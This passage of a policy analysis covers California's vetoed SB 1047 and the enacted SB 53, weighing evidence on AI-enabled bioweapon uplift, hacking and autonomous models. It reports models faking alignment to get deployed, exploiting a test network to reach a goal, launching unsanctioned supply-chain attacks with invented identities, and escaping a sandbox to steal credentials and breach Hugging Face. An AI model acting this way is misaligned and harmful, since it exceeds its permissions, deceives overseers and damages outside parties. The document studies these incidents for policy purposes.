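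In 2025, Anthropic acted on similar evidence when it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. In its own trials, novices did notably better at tasks related to acquiring biological weapons when they had its models, and this contributed to the decision. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, so the measured size of the effect may be unreliable. Still, a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product and then pay for extra protection.

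RAND also published a much more alarming paper than its 2024 study. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. Two experiments published in February 2026 tested the separate question of whether users could follow such guidance, with seemingly opposite results.

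Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

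*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models with their safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four of the 77 completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76.

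These findings are compatible. In the computer study, a model that knew the answer could supply it, but in the laboratory people had to handle live cells and equipment. Both laboratory groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models often made errors in work involving DNA sequences, and a beginner may not know enough to notice them. Asking good questions also takes skill. Even in the computer study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, and in the laboratory 40% of the participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work.

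The laboratory result is also much less certain than "four against five" suggests. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters, or with AI raising it from about 7% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

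Participants who had AI tended to do better on other measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells to the required standard, against 55% of the others (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help at most, and a very large effect is unlikely.

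We can learn little from that about people with scientific training, the group OpenAI was worried about in 2024. Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. The trial ended more than a year before the current models appeared, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it as a worst-case estimate. The two experiments and the test scores don't document any attack that a model helped someone carry out.

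### Cyberattacks

The 2024 evidence on hacking was more reassuring than the evidence on biology. Kapoor and colleagues found low marginal risk in one case, using open models to search software for flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in doing this with an open model. In reaching their conclusion, they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to such tools and that improving models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders.

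OpenAI rated o1 "low" risk for cybersecurity that September. It tested the model on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the final version of o1-preview solved 43% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and about 7% of the professional ones. Many of its professional-level successes relied on shortcuts that the organisers had missed. These scores did not suggest that the model could shut down a power grid.

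The evidence changed in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated computer networks without human help. In April, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in three of its ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks.

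The results for the hardest, Zero Energy, came on 1 December. It had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

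The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary product could not expect the same result against a well-defended company. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

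Tests on real software and hardware point the same way, though less dramatically. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
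| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Models' hacking abilities also improved faster than the testers expected. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

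Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. AISI found in 2026 that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, in the first half of 2027 anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra and run it without safeguards, as in the safeguards-off condition of the Zero Energy test. But AISI cautioned that its measurements could not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in capability.

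Some of the evidence now comes from real events rather than tests. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on frontier AI policy in California, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote that "previous hypothetical risks" had become documented concerns. Their examples were models that had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Their summary mentions no casualties and no damage near SB 1047's $500 million threshold.

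### Models acting on their own

In 2024 the evidence was weakest for the bill's third category of harm, in which a model acts with little human oversight. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their review because they considered it speculative, and OpenAI rated o1's autonomy "low".

Two outside groups had tested o1 for OpenAI. Apollo Research strongly urged o1-preview to pursue a goal and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes pretended to share the developers' aims so that they would deploy it. Apollo believed that o1-preview could not scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe, but admitted that its tests weren't designed to rule this out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, found o1 no better at long independent tasks than the best public model, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1 could do.

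A small accident during OpenAI's own testing was more suggestive. A bug had stopped a hacking challenge from starting, so o1-preview could not solve it as intended. The model searched the test network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to restart the challenge in a way that revealed the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but saw elements of power seeking in it, because the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal when the normal route was blocked.

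By 2026 there was evidence of the same tendency with higher stakes. In 29.2% of AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra launched a supply-chain attack without permission, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, and it invented identities to help (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Previous OpenAI models launched these attacks less often. The attacks affected no real systems.

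In 2026, AISI ran another exercise, comparing two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. During the exercise, agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October, AISI published an investigation into why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

This is the closest documented match to the bill's third category, because the models acted against real targets and nobody had asked them to. It was still far from a critical harm, and AISI reported no deaths or large losses in its summaries. The agents were already working on a hacking exercise, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an office or a bank. It does show that professional testers of dangerous behaviour could fail to contain it.

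### What could legislators have known?

When California's legislators voted in August 2024, they had two uplift studies. Neither had found a significant effect, and neither had tested a model newer than 2023. No model released by then had used enough computing power for SB 1047 to cover it, so the studies could not show whether covered models would be dangerous. Mouton and colleagues advised monitoring future models, and OpenAI thought later systems might give malicious actors "sizable benefits".

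The rest of the case for danger consisted largely of forecasts, which have had mixed success. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig expected the need for the bill's basic measures to look clearer within a year. By August 2025 a model had outscored most virologists and Anthropic had tightened its safeguards, but the laboratory trial that finished that month found no significant benefit to novices. Anthropic's warning that serious risks could arrive in one to three years looks more accurate, at least for hacking. Progress since then has counted against LeCun's expectation that it would be slow.

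In 2024, legislators could not reliably tell which of these experts would be right. Two weeks after their vote, OpenAI published hacking scores that would have supported LeCun's view, since o1-preview failed every college-level challenge. A little over two years later, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy.

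## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what did California enact instead?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, 17 days after OpenAI published its assessment of o1. His veto message cited neither that assessment nor any other test of a model. Newsom (2024) still wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, and said he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve". He also thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

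He gave four objections:

- The bill selected models by their size and cost instead of their actual risk.
- Smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".
- The bill ignored how people would use a model, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions".
- No "empirical trajectory analysis" lay behind it, by which he presumably meant a study, based on measurements, of how fast models are improving and where that leads.

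Only the complaint about trajectory analysis concerns evidence. Someone certain that AI would soon help terrorists could have made all the others, because they are about whether the bill fit the problem.

The objection about use is the weakest. Whether a hospital or a games company deploys a model matters a great deal for the risk of a bad diagnosis, but much less for the risk of critical harm, because a person who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot.

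Newsom's objections also conflicted with each other. He warned that small models can be dangerous, which is a reason for a law that covers more of them, but he also worried about stifling innovation. Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom wanted developers to adopt safety protocols, which was the bill's main requirement. Newsom didn't explain why these protocols had to wait for a trajectory analysis.

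Some observers suggested political reasons for the veto. Lobbyists, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities had pressed Newsom's office for a month, according to KQED's *California Blinks* (2024). The political scientist Thad Kousser thought officials who couldn't predict the bill's effects might have found a veto safer. Gary Marcus, a scientist critical of the industry, thought few politicians were willing to take on the largest technology companies. Both explanations are plausible, but neither man offered direct evidence of Newsom's reasons.

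### Did the bill pick the wrong models?

The bill used 10^26 operations as a proxy for capability, since models trained with more computing had generally been able to do more. The $100 million threshold was meant to exempt small companies, and Wiener stressed that most start-ups would never spend that much, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

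The amount of computing used to train a model is a popular measure for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested when he vetoed the bill, noted that there are accepted ways to measure it and that developers can estimate it before training begins. The companies that run the data centres may also be able to check it. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

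But an efficient model can fall below such a threshold. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to reach the same level of ability. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one. Newer "reasoning" models get some of their ability from extra computing while they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the computing needed for a given level of performance had fallen since the veto.

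SB 1047 let the state update the threshold for computing operations starting in 2027, but this would not have solved the problem, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $110 million and the price of computing then halves, the same run would cost $55 million, and the bill would not cover the resulting model. Lowering the operations threshold could not have changed that, because the state had no power to lower the cost threshold. Newsom didn't make this point, but it supports his position.

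It is a weaker argument for having no law at all. The first model to reach a dangerous level of ability will probably be expensive, and testing it would give some warning before cheaper models caught up. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". More than 60 people and organisations commented on their draft. Those who discussed compute thresholds all saw serious flaws in them but disagreed about whether to keep them.

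Newsom's alternative was to judge models by their actual risk, but a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, so test results can't determine who must protect a model from theft during training. Measures of a model's real-world effects come even later. Bommasani and colleagues found thresholds based on test results or real-world effects promising but hard to use, partly because nobody had settled which tests to trust. They concluded that training compute should never be the only criterion and works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

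SB 1047 came fairly close to that design. The operation count and the cost would have determined which developers had to run tests, and the test results would have determined whether they could release their models. But developers would have had to pay for security and annual audits for every covered model, including those that tests had shown to be harmless.

### The experts Newsom asked

On the day of the veto, Newsom said he would work with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, who had written against the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both urged the state's leaders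 to back the bill, reviewed a draft of the group's report, as did the sceptic Arvind Narayanan. The final version came out on 17 June 2025.

In the central dispute about evidence, the group's position was close to that of the bill's supporters. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policymakers should count predictions, modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evidence, along with harm that has already occurred. They argued that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. This position was notable because Li and Bommasani had earlier co-written the article demanding a high standard of evidence for burdensome policies. But the nuclear comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, while Bommasani and colleagues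 themselves describe the science of testing AI as immature.

They found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual abuse images, bias and privacy violations. For the risks SB 1047 addressed, which were AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, they described the evidence as "unclear but growing". Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, and others thought they could arrive within months.

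The group also described what had changed in the nine months since the veto. By late February 2025, OpenAI had raised its risk rating for both hacking and autonomy from "low" to "medium". In April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. It thought a revision of the model in the next few months might reach the critical level, at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. There was also more evidence of models deceiving their developers and recognising when they were being tested, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

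Most of this evidence came from the companies' own capability tests, and it did not establish how fast AI would progress. Experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and Bommasani and colleagues found partial evidence for all three. They recommended that the state gather better evidence through published safety information, outside testing, whistleblower protections and incident reports, but they did not endorse any particular bill.

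### What SB 53 requires

Wiener already had a bill before the legislature, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he added transparency rules based on the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29–8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

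The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps much of SB 1047's subject matter and drops most of its demands:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or doing very costly fine-tuning | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
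| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from some causes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down, and release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Audits | Every year, by an independent auditor | None |
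| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Liability | The state could also seek damages for harm | No new claim for damages from a catastrophe; existing law still applies |

SB 53 leaves the content of the safety framework to the developer. The developer has to explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the law doesn't "prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

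SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework even if nobody gets hurt, whereas SB 1047's fines required harm or an imminent threat. But the fines are tiny relative to revenue. They apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

SB 53 also defines harm from cyberattacks more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". SB 1047 would also have covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions for crippling the power grid. However, SB 53 explicitly covers models that evade the control of their developers or users.

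SB 53, the law Newsom signed, still uses the 10^26 threshold. It improves on SB 1047's version by dropping the requirement that training cost $100 million and by counting the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning. But it exempts smaller companies from most duties, although Bommasani and colleagues had warned that thresholds based on a company's size could miss important developers. The legislature conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need "additional legislation". Although Newsom had called adaptability "critical", SB 53 doesn't let a state agency update the definitions itself, as SB 1047 would have. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

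A month after the veto, the Carnegie Endowment urged legislators to preserve SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach, which let companies design their own safety protocols and had outsiders check them. SB 53 still relies on companies' own protocols but drops most of the outside checking. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators removed a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030. Legislators also replaced the requirement for a protocol written "in specific detail" with one for a description of the company's approach.

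Late amendments also narrowed the law's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) criticised this change in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who happens to discover a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered, get no new protections.

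### Who changed sides?

Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025). Anthropic, which had offered SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53 outright. Industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, though not out of enthusiasm. He said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The evidence of danger had grown by then, but his own experts still couldn't say how fast models would improve. SB 53's much lighter duties probably influenced his decision more than the analysis of how models would progress.

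OpenAI took longer to change its position. It opposed SB 1047 and then SB 53, but in August 2026, after its own models had attacked another company, it asked California to make SB 53 tougher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The attack that SB 53 missed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, with some safeguards off, in an isolated test environment. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected this environment to the internet, then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They stole credentials and broke into part of the company's production systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Mission Local reported that about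 700 AI agents took part.

Hugging Face itself detected and shut down the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test (KQED). Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes.

None of this triggered SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a model can break into a company for several days without SB 53 requiring anyone to tell the state.

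SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach, if its models were large and costly enough to be covered. The bill counted autonomous action that no user had requested as a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The public found out anyway, because Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. A company might be tempted to keep quiet if its models attacked a less vigilant victim. Arnold and Llerena argued in Lawfare that the incident showed the need for better rules on sharing information.

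The attack helps explain OpenAI's new position. Less than a month later, the company said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and paused some internal work until it had stronger security (Fortune (2026)). A tougher law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so safety may not have been its only motive.

Some of the law is working as planned. The Office of Emergency Services has opened a confidential channel for incident reports and for companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). It must give the legislature its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027. But the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney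 General's suspicions. In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that officials still had to make basic decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. They called SB 53 a "critical first step" but wanted the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. Singer, who was also a lead writer of the California Report, was partly judging his own idea.

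### Auditors, other states and Washington

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent auditing of AI, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised framework for auditors, including "independent verification organizations", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). WilmerHale counted California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia, although the governor's office called the standards the nation's first (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). WilmerHale expects audits to become a larger part of compliance. That would restore some of the checking that legislators removed from SB 53, though WilmerHale doesn't describe a yearly audit of every frontier developer like the one in SB 1047.

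New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models. Like SB 53, they rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It defends mandatory disclosure as the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. After the Hugging Face attack, Wiener and legislators from the other two states called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Their need to ask for a voluntary pact suggests that the state laws could compel little.

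Congress could still override all three laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. But according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has continued to oppose state rules for frontier models. At the end of September 2026, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own.

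A federal replacement would face the same difficulties as SB 1047. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised one proposed framework for relying on tests that don't exist yet. The framework also left "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on liability, evaluation and whistleblowers depended on that term.

Without waiting for federal action, California legislators introduced bills on 7 December 2026 that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). Requiring shutdown plans would revive one of the duties lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
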